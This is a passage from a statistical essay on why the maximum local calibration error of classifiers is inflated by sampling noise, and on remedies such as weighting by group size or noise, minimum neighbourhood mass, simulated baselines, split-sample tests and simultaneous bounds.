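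Leaving out an isolated anchor's own outcome also causes a problem, because the estimate then contains almost no information about inputs like the anchor. Suppose the anchor is far from all 10,000 other cases in its bin, and each of them has a weight of 0.0001. With the anchor's outcome, the effective sample size is 4, and the anchor supplies half of the estimate. Without it, the effective sample size is 10,000, so the estimate varies little, but it describes only the calibration of distant cases.

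Published definitions differ on whether to include the anchor. Barbera and colleagues leave it out when they define local calibration but include it in their formulas for average LCE and MLCE. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar avoid the issue by using a separate set of neighbours, but that set must exclude the classifier's training data, because a classifier is often more accurate on data it was trained on.

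### The largest of many noisy estimates

The estimated maximum is biased upward for a simple reason. Let $x^*$ be the anchor with the largest true local error. The maximum over all anchors is at least as large as the estimate at $x^*$, so

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_x|s_\gamma(x)|\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[|s_\gamma(x^*)|\big]\;\ge\;\big|\mathbb E[s_\gamma(x^*)]\big|.$$

The right-hand side is the largest true LCE among the anchors. The average reported maximum is therefore at least this large, and it is strictly larger whenever another anchor's estimate can exceed the estimate at $x^*$ by chance.

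To see how large the bias can be, suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives every input a confidence of 0.9. The inputs fall into 1,000 separate regions, and the kernel is 1 for two inputs in the same region and 0 for two inputs in different regions. The true MLCE is zero.

With 10 cases in each region, we expect one mistake per region. The probability that a given region has five or more is about 0.0016. Across 1,000 regions, the probability that at least one does is $1-(1-0.0016)^{1000}$, or about 80%. Five mistakes in ten mean an accuracy of 0.5, which is 0.4 below the expected 0.9, so the reported maximum is at least 0.4 in about 80% of evaluations. In 14% of them it is at least 0.5.

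| Cases per region | Standard deviation of one signed error | Mean reported average LCE | Mean reported MLCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 0.008 | 0.03 |

Without sampling noise, every figure in the last two columns would be zero. The average LCE is also inflated, because absolute values cannot cancel, but the maximum is inflated four to six times as much.

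The bias is most misleading when the regions differ in size. Suppose 990 regions have 1,000 cases each and the other ten have only 10 each. The ten small regions together contain about 0.01% of all cases. The largest chance error among the big regions will be about 0.03. A small region gives an LCE of at least 0.1 unless the classifier makes exactly one mistake there, so the maximum comes from a small region in more than 99.99% of evaluations. An evaluator would then name one of these ten regions as the worst, although the classifier is equally good everywhere.

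This bias is much smaller for a large region with a serious error. Classifier B from earlier had an accuracy of 40% on 400 X-rays from an old scanner, at a confidence of 0.9. The standard deviation of that accuracy is only 0.024, so the reported LCE will nearly always be between 0.45 and 0.55. If all the other neighbourhoods are also large, chance cannot produce an error close to this in any of them. If some contain only a handful of cases, one of them can still have a larger estimated error by chance, which hides the real problem with the scanner's images.

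The reported maximum can also be too low, because a test set may contain no cases from the worst region. If a region makes up 0.1% of inputs, a random test set of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of missing it.

### Overlapping neighbourhoods

In practice, kernel neighbourhoods overlap, and there is usually one for each test case. Nearby anchors share most of their neighbours, so 10,000 anchors give fewer than 10,000 independent chances of a large error. But counting only the neighbourhoods that fit side by side without overlapping underestimates the effective number of chances.

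For example, placing 10,000 cases on a line and averaging every run of ten consecutive cases gives 9,991 overlapping neighbourhoods instead of 1,000 separate ones. For the same perfectly calibrated classifier, the probability that at least one neighbourhood has an LCE of 0.4 or more rises from 80% to over 99%, and the probability of 0.5 or more rises from 14% to about 50%. These probabilities are roughly what 4,000 separate regions would give.

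Overlapping neighbourhoods raise the probability of an inflated maximum because one of them usually contains the whole of a chance cluster of mistakes, whereas fixed boundaries can split the cluster between two regions. In a feature space with several dimensions, a neighbourhood can shift in more directions, so there are more ways to surround a cluster.

The number of separate regions affects the typical maximum much less than the number of cases in each region does. With 100 cases per region, increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 4,000 raises the typical maximum only from 0.11 to 0.12. Reducing the number of cases per region from 100 to 10 raises it to 0.40.

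### How the bandwidth trades noise for blur

A larger bandwidth increases the effective sample size and so reduces the noise, but it can dilute a real error. The best choice depends on the size of the badly calibrated region, which we don't know in advance.

Suppose we have 100,000 cases, and a classifier assigns confidence 0.9 to each. Accuracy is 0.6 in one region of 100 cases and 0.9 everywhere else. For simplicity, we treat each neighbourhood as a separate group of equally weighted cases.

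| Cases per neighbourhood | Expected error in the bad region | Typical largest error elsewhere through chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The problem is clear only at the middle neighbourhood size. With 10 cases per neighbourhood, larger chance errors hide the real one. With 1,000, the 100 bad cases are averaged with 900 good ones, which shrinks the measured error to about the level of the noise.

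Barbera and colleagues' upper limit on the average LCE expresses this trade-off. We met its distance term when choosing the bandwidth. The whole limit applies to a classifier whose predictions differ by at most $\tau$ from the local class frequencies. With $n$ cases and $C$ classes, it holds with a probability of at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{average LCE}\;\le\;\tau+\frac2n\sum_i\sqrt{\frac{\log(2nC/\delta)}{2\,n_{\mathrm{eff},i}}}+\text{distance term}.$$

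The term $\tau$ is the calibration error the definition allows. The square-root terms measure noise, which grows as the bandwidth shrinks and the effective sample sizes fall. The distance term grows with the bandwidth.

The bound gives the correct direction of the trade-off, but it's too loose to use for choosing a bandwidth. With 10,000 cases, ten classes, $\delta=0.05$ and an effective sample size of 100 at every anchor, the noise term alone is 0.55, while the average LCE of a ten-class classifier cannot exceed 0.2 because the formula divides by the number of classes.

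One step of the proof is more useful for the maximum. It limits the noise at every anchor and for every class at once. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{noise at anchor }i\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\log(2nC/\delta)}{2\,n_{\mathrm{eff},i}}}\qquad\text{for all anchors and classes.}$$

In the TissueMNIST experiment, the classifier without recalibration had an MLCE of 0.970. With about 82,500 test images, eight classes and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is about 17, so noise can reach 0.97 only if the effective sample size is about nine or less. Either some neighbourhoods had very few effective cases or part of the error was real, and we can't determine which from the reported maximum alone.

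### The sample-size theorem

Luo and colleagues' convergence proof also gives a number of cases that is enough to bring every estimated signed local error within $\varepsilon$ of its population value. The estimated MLCE is then within $\varepsilon$ too, provided we take the maximum over the same inputs in both. The theorem makes three assumptions beyond independent sampling:

- **A smooth kernel.** The weight depends on the feature difference divided by $\gamma$, lies between 0 and 1, and changes at a limited rate $L$.
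- **A bounded feature space.** For any small radius $\rho$, about $(c/\rho)^d$ points are enough to have one within $\rho$ of every input and in the same confidence bin. Here $d$ is the number of features and $c$ is a constant.
- **A minimum expected weight.** For every possible input $x$, a random new case has an expected kernel weight of at least $\alpha$, where cases outside the confidence bin of $x$ count as zero.

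$\alpha$ measures how sparse the sparsest neighbourhood is. With $n$ cases, the expected total weight around any input is at least $n\alpha$. For the 1,000 equal regions, $\alpha$ is 0.001. $\alpha$ cannot exceed the smallest share of cases in any confidence bin that an input can fall in. A single very isolated kind of input is enough to bring it close to zero.

For the Laplacian kernel, $\alpha$ increases with the bandwidth $\gamma$, because a larger bandwidth raises every weight. The main text of the paper says instead that $\alpha$ depends inversely on $\gamma$.

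The theorem also assumes that the feature map is a fixed function. Standard t-SNE computes its map from the evaluated cases, so the theorem does not directly cover the experiments that use t-SNE.

The proof treats the numerator and denominator of the population value separately. The denominator is the expected weight, which is at least $\alpha$.

1. Choose a finite set of $N$ inputs that covers the feature space. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded independent values is likely to be from its expectation. Applied to all $N$ inputs together, it shows that the estimated numerators are within $\alpha\varepsilon/10$ of the true ones, and the estimated denominators within $\alpha^2\varepsilon/10$, if $n$ is large enough.
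2. These limits keep the ratio within $\varepsilon$ of its true value at each of the $N$ inputs. The strict limit on the denominator requires $n$ to be of order $\log N/(\alpha^4\varepsilon^2)$.
3. Any other input is close to one of the $N$ and in the same bin. The kernel is smooth, so the numerator and denominator hardly change between the two inputs, and the result extends to the whole space.

Covering the space takes a number of inputs that is exponential in $d$, so $\log N$ is proportional to $d$. This gives a sufficient sample size of

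$$n\;\approx\;\frac{d}{\alpha^4\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. For 50 features, $\alpha=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this is $50/(10^{-8}\times0.0025)$, or about $2\times10^{12}$ cases. The constants and logarithms would raise it further. Luo and colleagues' ImageNet test set has 25,000 images and their crime test set has 500 neighbourhoods, so the theorem offers no practical assurance for either.

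The theorem's trillions of cases are enough to measure MLCE, but far fewer may do. Suppose all inputs have the same confidence and fall into 100 equally common regions, so that $\alpha$ is again 0.01. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,700 cases per region keep all 100 estimated errors within 0.05 of their true values with 95% probability. That is 170,000 cases in total, about one ten-millionth of the theorem's figure.

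Much of the gap comes from the fourth power of $\alpha$, which a small change to the proof can avoid. In step 2, Luo and colleagues use only the fact that the estimated numerator is at most 1. But residuals are at most 1 in size, so the estimated numerator cannot exceed the estimated denominator. With this limit, the denominator needs an accuracy of only about $\alpha\varepsilon$, and the requirement falls to order $d/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$, or $2\times10^8$ cases. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which uses the fact that weights with a small average have a small variance, lowers it further to order $d/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, or $2\times10^6$ cases, again before constants and logarithms.

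The last version agrees with the effective sample size. The sparsest neighbourhood has a total weight of about $n\alpha$, so its noise is of order $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. To bring this noise below $\varepsilon$, $n$ must be about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, times an extra factor for checking many neighbourhoods at once.

### How the largest error of kernel regression shrinks

The signed local error is a form of kernel regression, which estimates a curve or surface from weighted averages of nearby observations. The standard theory of kernel regression also covers the largest error over the whole input space, so we can compare that theory with the theorem.

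If the bandwidth stays fixed, the largest noise shrinks like $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, so halving it takes roughly four times as many cases. Luo and colleagues' theorem has the same dependence on $\varepsilon$, so it is loose in $\alpha$ but not in $\varepsilon$. As $n$ grows, the estimate still approaches only the smoothed error at that bandwidth.

To approach the calibration error at each individual input, the bandwidth has to shrink as the data grow. Barbera and colleagues list the usual conditions: $\gamma$ must tend to zero, while $n\gamma^d$ tends to infinity so that neighbourhoods still fill up. If the true probabilities are smooth, the error from blurring is of order $\gamma^2$. The largest noise is of order $\sqrt{\log n/(n\gamma^d)}$. The best bandwidth makes the two about equal, which gives

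$$\text{largest error}\;\approx\;\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{2/(d+4)}.$$

The formula for a typical error has the same exponent as the formula for the largest error, but no logarithm. The maximum is therefore only slightly harder to estimate than the average in this idealised setting. The setting assumes that every part of the feature space has a reasonable density of cases, which is not true when some regions are sparse.

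The number of features matters far more. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the largest error takes about 11 times as many cases with three features and about 130 million times as many with 50. The theorem's requirement is proportional to $d$ only if $\alpha$ is held fixed, and $\alpha$ also depends on $d$. If the features are spread evenly over a 50-dimensional space, halving the bandwidth divides the expected weight by about $2^{50}$, or $10^{15}$.

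Features from real networks usually vary mainly along relatively few directions, so the relevant $d$ can be much smaller than the length of the feature vector. Even so, with 50 PCA features, the bandwidth cannot shrink far before the neighbourhoods become empty.

### The same bias in other metrics

This kind of upward bias also occurs in simpler metrics, where it is easier to measure. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) studied a version of ECE that squares the bin gaps before averaging them. They fitted a smooth distribution to the confidences of ten image networks and a smooth curve to the accuracy at each confidence. They used these fits to generate artificial test sets with a known calibration error, then compared the known error with the measured one.

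One simulation drew 200 cases at a time from a perfectly calibrated network and measured calibration error with the standard 15 equal-width bins. Over a million repetitions, the measured error was systematically far above zero. The bias grew as the true error shrank, which makes sense because a bin's gap can't be negative, so at perfect calibration every deviation counts as an error.

Equal-width bins had more bias than bins with equal numbers of cases. The CIFAR networks gave most images a high confidence, which left the lower equal-width bins almost empty. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023) also warn in *TCE* that estimates from such bins are unreliable. Their metric is the percentage of predictions that a statistical test rejects as inconsistent with the outcomes in their bin. Even this metric has a baseline above zero, because a test at the 5% level rejects up to about 5% of perfectly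 calibrated predictions.

Roelofs and colleagues also asked how large a calibration error must be to be detected reliably with a 5% false alarm rate. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases the error had to exceed 10%. These figures are for an average over the whole test set. A single neighbourhood contains only a fraction of those cases, and anyone looking for the worst one must also correct for having searched many neighbourhoods. Roelofs and colleagues left MCE, the ordinary metric most similar to MLCE, to future work.

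Research on fairness provides direct evidence about maxima. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six metrics that summarise how much a model's performance differs between groups of people, including the largest deviation of any group from the average and the difference between the best and worst groups. It proves for some of the metrics that sampling noise inflates them, and uses simulations to study all six.

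The simulations divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, with true performance spread evenly between a lower limit and 0.9. All six metrics overestimated the differences between groups. The bias grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. A model could therefore appear to treat languages less equally than age groups just because there are more languages. MLCE has the same problem if we compare two feature maps, bandwidths or test sets that produce neighbourhoods of different sizes.

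For the variance between groups, the size of the bias has an exact formula:

$$\mathbb E[\text{measured variance}]=\text{true variance}+\text{average sampling variance of the groups}.$$

For example, with 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 0.8 in every group, the second term is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. Sampling noise alone then gives the measured accuracies a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points.

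Bootstrap uncertainty intervals can fail to reveal this inflation. The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed cases, with replacement, and records how much the metric varies. But the observed accuracies already contain noise, and resampling adds about the same amount again. Lum and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets, each with 100 equally accurate groups, and computed a 95% bootstrap interval for the variance in accuracy across groups in each dataset. None of the intervals contained the true value of zero. When the groups did differ, the intervals contained the true value in only 10% to 15% of the datasets. A bootstrap interval around MLCE has the same weakness, because small neighbourhoods can produce new extreme values in each resample.

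The bias can also change the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people in a US census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations of the two. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set. Without a correction for noise, the model seemed clearly better at recognising high earners in some racial and age groups than in others, but after the correction the intervals for the differences included zero. There were too few data to tell whether the model treats the groups equally.

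Larger groups reduce the noise but can hide real errors, as a larger bandwidth can. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, calculates exactly how fine a division the data can support in a related problem, where models predict a full probability distribution for a number, such as tomorrow's temperature. For each case, we can compute the probability that the model gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the model is calibrated, these probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1, so equal-width bins should all receive about the same number of cases.

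Let $\varepsilon$ be the total absolute difference between the bins' true shares and equal shares. For a small $\varepsilon$, the strength of the evidence is about $n\varepsilon^2/\sqrt{2N}$ with $N$ bins, so it falls as we add bins. If $R$ is the highest acceptable sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities, the largest usable number of bins is

$$N_{\max}=\left\lfloor\frac{n^2\varepsilon^4}{8\,[\Phi^{-1}(1-R/2)]^2}\right\rfloor,$$

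where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives quantiles of the normal distribution. In Kipnis's example, the errors alternate between too high and too low 50 times across the range, with a total size of 0.127. With 5,000 cases and $R=0.1$, the limit is 303 bins. With too few bins, the alternating errors cancel within each bin, and with far more than 303 the test loses its power. An error half as large would allow only 18 bins, because the limit depends on the fourth power of $\varepsilon$.

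This formula does not give a bandwidth for MLCE, because it concerns errors added up over all bins, while MLCE measures the error in the worst neighbourhood, and because a classifier's confidence bins are not uniform. But in both problems, the number of cases and the size of the error we want to find limit how finely we can divide the data.

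## Ways to keep noise from deciding the maximum

Chance inflates the estimated MLCE because the maximum gives all neighbourhoods equal weight, however few cases they contain. We can give errors in those with few cases less weight, which changes the quantity we measure. Alternatively, we can keep MLCE and change how we estimate it or what we compare it with.

### Weighting an error by the size of its group

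Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated on every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, and the collection can include every group that four attributes together can describe. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration for predictors of yes-or-no outcomes. In our setting, the outcome is whether the classifier's label is correct, and the predicted probability is its confidence.

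Their definition lets us set aside up to a share $\alpha$ of each group's members, where $\alpha$ is a chosen tolerance. Among the rest, the average residual at every predicted value must be at most $\alpha$ in absolute value. A gap of 0.30 counts the same in a small group as in a large one, but the results cover only groups that make up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population. The number of cases their learning algorithm needs grows like $1/\gamma^{3/2}$, so lowering the minimum share from 10% to 1% requires about 32 times as many cases.

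Later work often drops the minimum share and weights the errors instead. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, define the multicalibration error as

$$\sup_{c,\,w}\Big|\mathbb E\big[c(X)\,w(\hat p(X))\,R\big]\Big|.$$

The residual here is the outcome minus the confidence, and reversing the order would not change the absolute value. If $c$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and $w$ does the same for a confidence bin, the expectation is the average residual of the group's cases in that bin multiplied by their share of the whole population. A gap of 0.30 on 1% of people therefore counts as 0.003, which is less than the 0.005 from a gap of 0.01 on half the population, so the smaller gap would set the maximum.

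The weighting also shrinks the noise. For a group with share $q$ of the $n$ cases and accuracy $p$, the standard deviation of the weighted error is $\sqrt{q\,p(1-p)/n}$. With 10,000 cases and an accuracy of 0.9, this is 0.003 for the whole population and 0.0001 for a group of ten. Tiny groups can no longer dominate the maximum by chance, but even their real errors can hardly affect it.

If the weighted maximum is $\varepsilon$, the gap for a group's cases in one bin is at most $\varepsilon/q$, where $q$ is those cases' share of the population. For $\varepsilon=0.003$, the gap is at most 0.006 if the cases make up half the population and 0.30 if they make up 1%. If they make up less than 0.3%, the limit exceeds 1 and so doesn't restrict the gap.

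### How much data multicalibration needs

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ cases, apart from logarithmic factors, are needed and are enough to learn a predictor whose share-weighted error is at most $\varepsilon$ in every group, if the number of groups may grow as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. This error adds up the gaps at all predicted values. Ordinary calibration needs only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases, because always predicting the overall rate of the outcome is already calibrated. For an error of 0.01, that is roughly 10,000 cases instead of 1,000,000.

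With a fixed number of groups, the exponent returns to 2, because $k$ groups divide the population into at most $2^k$ cells and it is enough to predict the average outcome in each cell. But 20 groups can produce about a million cells, so the constant in front of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ can be very large.

Small groups make the requirement much harder to meet. To guarantee that a group with a 1% share has a gap of at most 0.05, $\varepsilon$ must be 0.0005, and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is then 8 billion.

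Checking a finished classifier takes less data than learning a multicalibrated one. The number of cases needed is about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ times the logarithm of the number of group-bin combinations. Futami and Ishida derive this dependence for data with incomplete labels, and it also holds for ordinary labelled data. With the same number of cases, going from 1,000 combinations to a million raises the estimation error by only about 40%.

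### Cutoff calibration error

We can apply the same weighting to ranges of confidence instead of groups of people. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose the cutoff calibration error,

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{cutoff}}=\sup_{I}\Big|\mathbb E\big[R\,\mathbf 1\{\hat p(X)\in I\}\big]\Big|,$$

where $I$ ranges over all intervals of confidence. MCE is also a maximum over ranges of confidence, but it uses fixed bins and gives a nearly empty bin the same weight as a full one. Here, the gap in an interval counts in proportion to the share of cases in it.

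This weighting makes the metric possible to estimate without assumptions about the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the value in a sample of $n$ cases differs from the true value by at most

$$\frac{20+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The limit at 95% probability is 0.22 for 10,000 cases and 0.022 for a million. The constant makes this limit very loose. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with all confidences close to 0.9, the value measured on 10,000 cases averages only about 0.005.

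ECE offers no such guarantee. Rossellini and colleagues prove that if outcomes are noisy, any procedure that is guaranteed to achieve a low ECE for every data distribution must usually return a predictor that takes at most about $n^2$ distinct values on most inputs. A method with a smooth output, such as Platt scaling, therefore cannot guarantee a low ECE for every distribution.

A low cutoff error also limits how much someone can lose by relying on the confidences. If they act whenever the confidence passes a threshold suited to their losses, no non-decreasing adjustment of the confidences could lower their expected loss by more than twice the cutoff error. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that this guarantee leaves out other kinds of adjustment. They propose a measure that covers every way of exchanging one action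 for another, provided the decision maker uses a coarser version of the confidences. They also show how to estimate it from a sample at close to the best possible rate.

Neither measure can replace MLCE, because both depend only on confidences and outcomes. For our two kinds of input at confidence 0.8, with average residuals of −0.15 and +0.15, both measures are zero.

### Weighting an error by its noise

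To find errors of that kind, we can compute a cutoff error within each group and compare the groups. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Kuiper statistic. For each group $k$, we sort the cases by confidence, keep a running total of their residuals starting from zero, and divide each total by the number of cases in the group. The Kuiper statistic $D_k$ is the highest resulting value minus the lowest. If no two confidences are equal, it equals the sample version of the group's cutoff calibration error.

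Guy and colleagues divide each statistic by the noise we would expect in it. Their metric is

$$M=\max_k\;D_k\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_k},\qquad \sigma_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in G_k}\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)},$$

where group 0 is the whole population and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the group's average residual under perfect calibration. (For surveys, they also include sampling weights.) If the confidences in a group are distributed much like those in the population, $\sigma_0/\sigma_k$ is the square root of the group's share. A gap of 0.30 on 1% of people then counts as 0.03, ten times as much as under weighting by share.

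The four invented classifiers from earlier show the difference. The table covers the case where the groups include the badly calibrated images, every confidence is 0.9, and there is no sampling noise.

| Classifier | MLCE | Weighted by share | Weighted by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: off by 0.02 everywhere | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B: off by 0.50 on 4% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| C: off by 0.50 on 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.016 |
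| D: off by 0.10 everywhere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Weighting by share gives A and B the same score, so it loses the distinction that motivated MLCE. Weighting by noise keeps that distinction but rates C as slightly better than A.

We can weight kernel neighbourhoods in the same way, by dividing LCE by $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}$, where $w_i$ is the normalised kernel weight. In our ten-case example, the LCE of 0.44 at case 1 is less than 1.7 standard deviations, while the LCE of 0.25 at case 8 is 2.2, so case 8 becomes the worst anchor. This is weak evidence too, because a perfectly calibrated classifier would make at least one mistake on the four cases in that bin 19% of the time.

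### The California test

Guy and colleagues tried their metric on a census survey of 134,094 households in California, using a quarter of them as the test set. A model made of decision trees used eleven variables to predict whether a household had a tablet computer. They generated about 1,000 groups by repeatedly splitting the households along randomly chosen variables and keeping one part, stopping before a group fell below ten households. They measured calibration before and after recalibrating the model with isotonic regression.

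| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kuiper statistic, all households | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Perfect-calibration baseline for all households | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Noise-weighted maximum | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Plain maximum over groups | 0.407 | 0.535 |
| Perfect-calibration baseline for the worst group | 0.204 | 0.186 |

Recalibration reduced the error for all households to the level expected by chance and cut the noise-weighted maximum by more than two thirds, but the plain maximum rose. Judging from their baselines, the worst groups held the equivalent of at most about 15 and 18 equally weighted households.

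These two baselines understate the effect of chance. Each is the average Kuiper statistic of one perfectly calibrated group chosen in advance, but these groups were the worst of about 1,000. In units of $\sigma_k$, the maxima are about 3.2 before recalibration and 4.6 after. Under a normal approximation, the largest value among 1,000 separate, perfectly calibrated groups would typically be about 3.8. So chance easily explains the 0.407. The 0.535 may include some real error, although the approximation is rough for so few households.

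The noise-weighted maximum after recalibration is about 6.1 in the same units, so at least one group very probably remained miscalibrated, even though the figure for all households looked perfect. The plain maximum could not have supported this conclusion.

Guy and colleagues acknowledge that when groups are far from calibrated, the weighting reduces the contribution of small groups whose errors would otherwise have strongly affected the maximum. When the whole population is badly calibrated, the metric mostly reflects that. In California, for example, the noise-weighted maximum before recalibration was the Kuiper statistic for all households.

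### A minimum amount of data in each neighbourhood

The simplest way to limit noise while keeping MLCE unweighted is to leave out neighbourhoods with too little data and take the maximum over the rest. It is better to set a minimum on the kernel mass than on the effective sample size, because an isolated anchor can have a large effective sample size from thousands of distant cases that each have a tiny weight. A minimum kernel mass excludes such anchors and guarantees an effective sample size at least as large as that minimum.

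The California groups had a floor of ten households, which was far too low. Suppose we want the noise at all of 10,000 anchors to stay below 0.10 with 95% probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, an effective sample size of about 650 at each anchor is enough at any accuracy. If the accuracy is about 0.9, a normal approximation suggests roughly 190.

An evaluator can set a minimum amount of data per neighbourhood and report the largest error among the neighbourhoods that meet it. The evaluator has to set this minimum before seeing the results, because otherwise it is easy to choose one that excludes an embarrassing region. The evaluator should also report what share of inputs fell in neighbourhoods below the minimum and describe some of those inputs.

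Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. In the census data they analyse, some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one.

### Simulating a perfectly calibrated classifier

A large MLCE means little until we know how large it would be by chance. We can find out by simulating outcomes that match the stated confidences exactly:

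1. Fix the feature map, bandwidth, confidence bins, anchors and floor, and compute MLCE from the real outcomes.
2. For each case $i$, draw an artificial outcome that is "correct" with probability $\hat p(x_i)$ and "wrong" otherwise.
3. Compute MLCE again from the artificial outcomes, with the same confidences and kernel weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 1,000 times. The average of the simulated values is the perfect-calibration baseline.
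5. Count the simulated values at least as large as the real one, add 1 and divide by 1,001. The result is a p-value for the hypothesis that every confidence is exactly right.

The kernel weights stay the same across repetitions, so the repetitions take little compute. If the feature map was trained on the same outcomes, however, step 3 has to include retraining it, because a learned feature map can also fit noise.

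For the ten-case example, we can go through all possible outcomes instead of simulating. A perfectly calibrated classifier with those ten confidences would have an MLCE of 0.44 or more about 20% of the time.

Subtracting the baseline from the observed MLCE is not a valid correction. Suppose a large region has a true error of 0.50, all other regions are well calibrated, and the baseline is 0.11. The observed maximum is then close to 0.50, which is correct, but subtracting the baseline would give about 0.39.

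A small p-value shows only that the classifier is miscalibrated somewhere. With enough data, an overconfidence of 0.001 everywhere would produce one. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) instead tests whether any error exceeds a tolerance $t$. For overconfidence, we can adapt this method by simulating each prediction as correct with probability $\hat p(x_i)-t$ (or 0 if this is negative) and comparing the largest signed error in the real data with the largest in each simulation.

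They prove that such a test never exceeds its stated false-alarm rate, whatever the sample size. To see why, suppose we draw one random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1 for each case. The real prediction is correct when $U_i$ is below its true probability, and the simulated one is correct when $U_i$ is below $\hat p(x_i)-t$. If no confidence exceeds its true probability by more than $t$, the real prediction is correct whenever the simulated one is. The simulated overconfidence is then at least as large as the real overconfidence at every anchor, so its maximum is at least as large too.

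Simulation also works for very large searches. In *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, Zhang and Neill (2016) look for the most miscalibrated subgroup that a set of categorical variables can define. Four variables with five values each define about 920,000 subgroups, so Zhang and Neill use a fast approximate search. They repeat it on simulated outcomes to obtain a p-value.

They applied the search to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, after adjusting its predictions for the number of earlier offences. Among 1,101 men under 25, 60% reoffended, compared with a prediction of 50% (p < 0.005). Among 202 women charged with misdemeanours who had risk scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10, 21% reoffended, compared with a prediction of 38% (p < 0.035). The second group leaves out the scores in between, which makes it harder to believe that it is a natural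 group, despite the p-value.

### Finding the region on one half and measuring it on the other

The p-value doesn't measure the size of the worst error. To estimate that size fairly, we can split the data at random, use the first half to find the worst anchor, and measure the error around that anchor on the second half. Because we didn't use the second half to choose the anchor, chance is as likely to lower the signed error there as to raise it.

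Suppose there are 1,000 regions of 100 cases each at confidence 0.9. One region has an accuracy of 0.6 and the others have 0.9. After the split, each half has 50 cases per region. The bad region's expected error is 0.30, and the largest chance error elsewhere is typically about 0.16, so the bad region nearly always has the largest error in the first half. The estimate from the second half has a standard deviation of 0.07, so a 95% interval around 0.30 would run from 0.16 to 0.44.

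If the classifier were perfectly calibrated, a search of the first half would still find a worst region, with an error of around 0.16. That region's signed error on the second half would be near zero. Zhang and Neill saw a milder version of this on real data. The biases they found on one half had the same direction on the other half but were smaller.

The confirmed error is also a lower limit for the true MLCE, since the MLCE is the maximum over all regions. It does not limit how large the error can be in other regions. Splitting leaves each stage with only half of the data, so small regions are easier to miss in the search and harder to confirm afterwards.

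Feng and colleagues make fuller use of the split by training several models on the first part to predict residuals. They then sort the remaining cases by predicted residual and, starting with the largest predicted errors, add up the actual residuals, each weighted by its prediction. If a region is badly calibrated, the running total climbs steeply and then levels off. The peak height is the test statistic, and the peak's position shows roughly how many cases the region contains. They set the significance threshold by simulating outcomes.

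This method can detect a region of any shape, including one made of separate pieces. In an audit of a model that predicts mortality, it had more than twice the power of existing tests. Feng and colleagues also developed a cross-validated version that uses every case for both training and testing. This version has more power, but it guarantees the false-alarm rate only when the sample is large and the trained models are stable.

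The result of a split-sample test can depend on the random split. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) describes a model with only moderate evidence of miscalibration. The test usually rejected calibration, but in four splits the statistic fell below the rejection threshold of 20. Evaluators should fix the split in advance or report results from several splits.

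### Bounds that hold for every region at once

Splitting the data gives us a claim about one neighbourhood. To make claims about all of them at once, we need a margin of error for each neighbourhood such that, with 95% probability, every true error is within its margin of the estimate. The largest "estimate minus margin" is then a lower limit for MLCE, and the largest "estimate plus margin" is an upper limit.

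Such margins are wide. For the 1,000 regions of 100 cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.23, so the region with an observed error of 0.30 has a true error of at least 0.07. We could not show that any region has a true error below 0.23, even one with an observed error of zero.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, obtain narrower margins with the bootstrap. They resample the data to estimate how far the group estimates move from their original values, then use the largest deviation to set a margin for each group. Lum and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for differences between groups can miss the true value almost every time, but those intervals describe a summary of all groups that noise has already inflated. Cherian and Candès's method covers calibration if the residual is the measure of performance and zero is the target.

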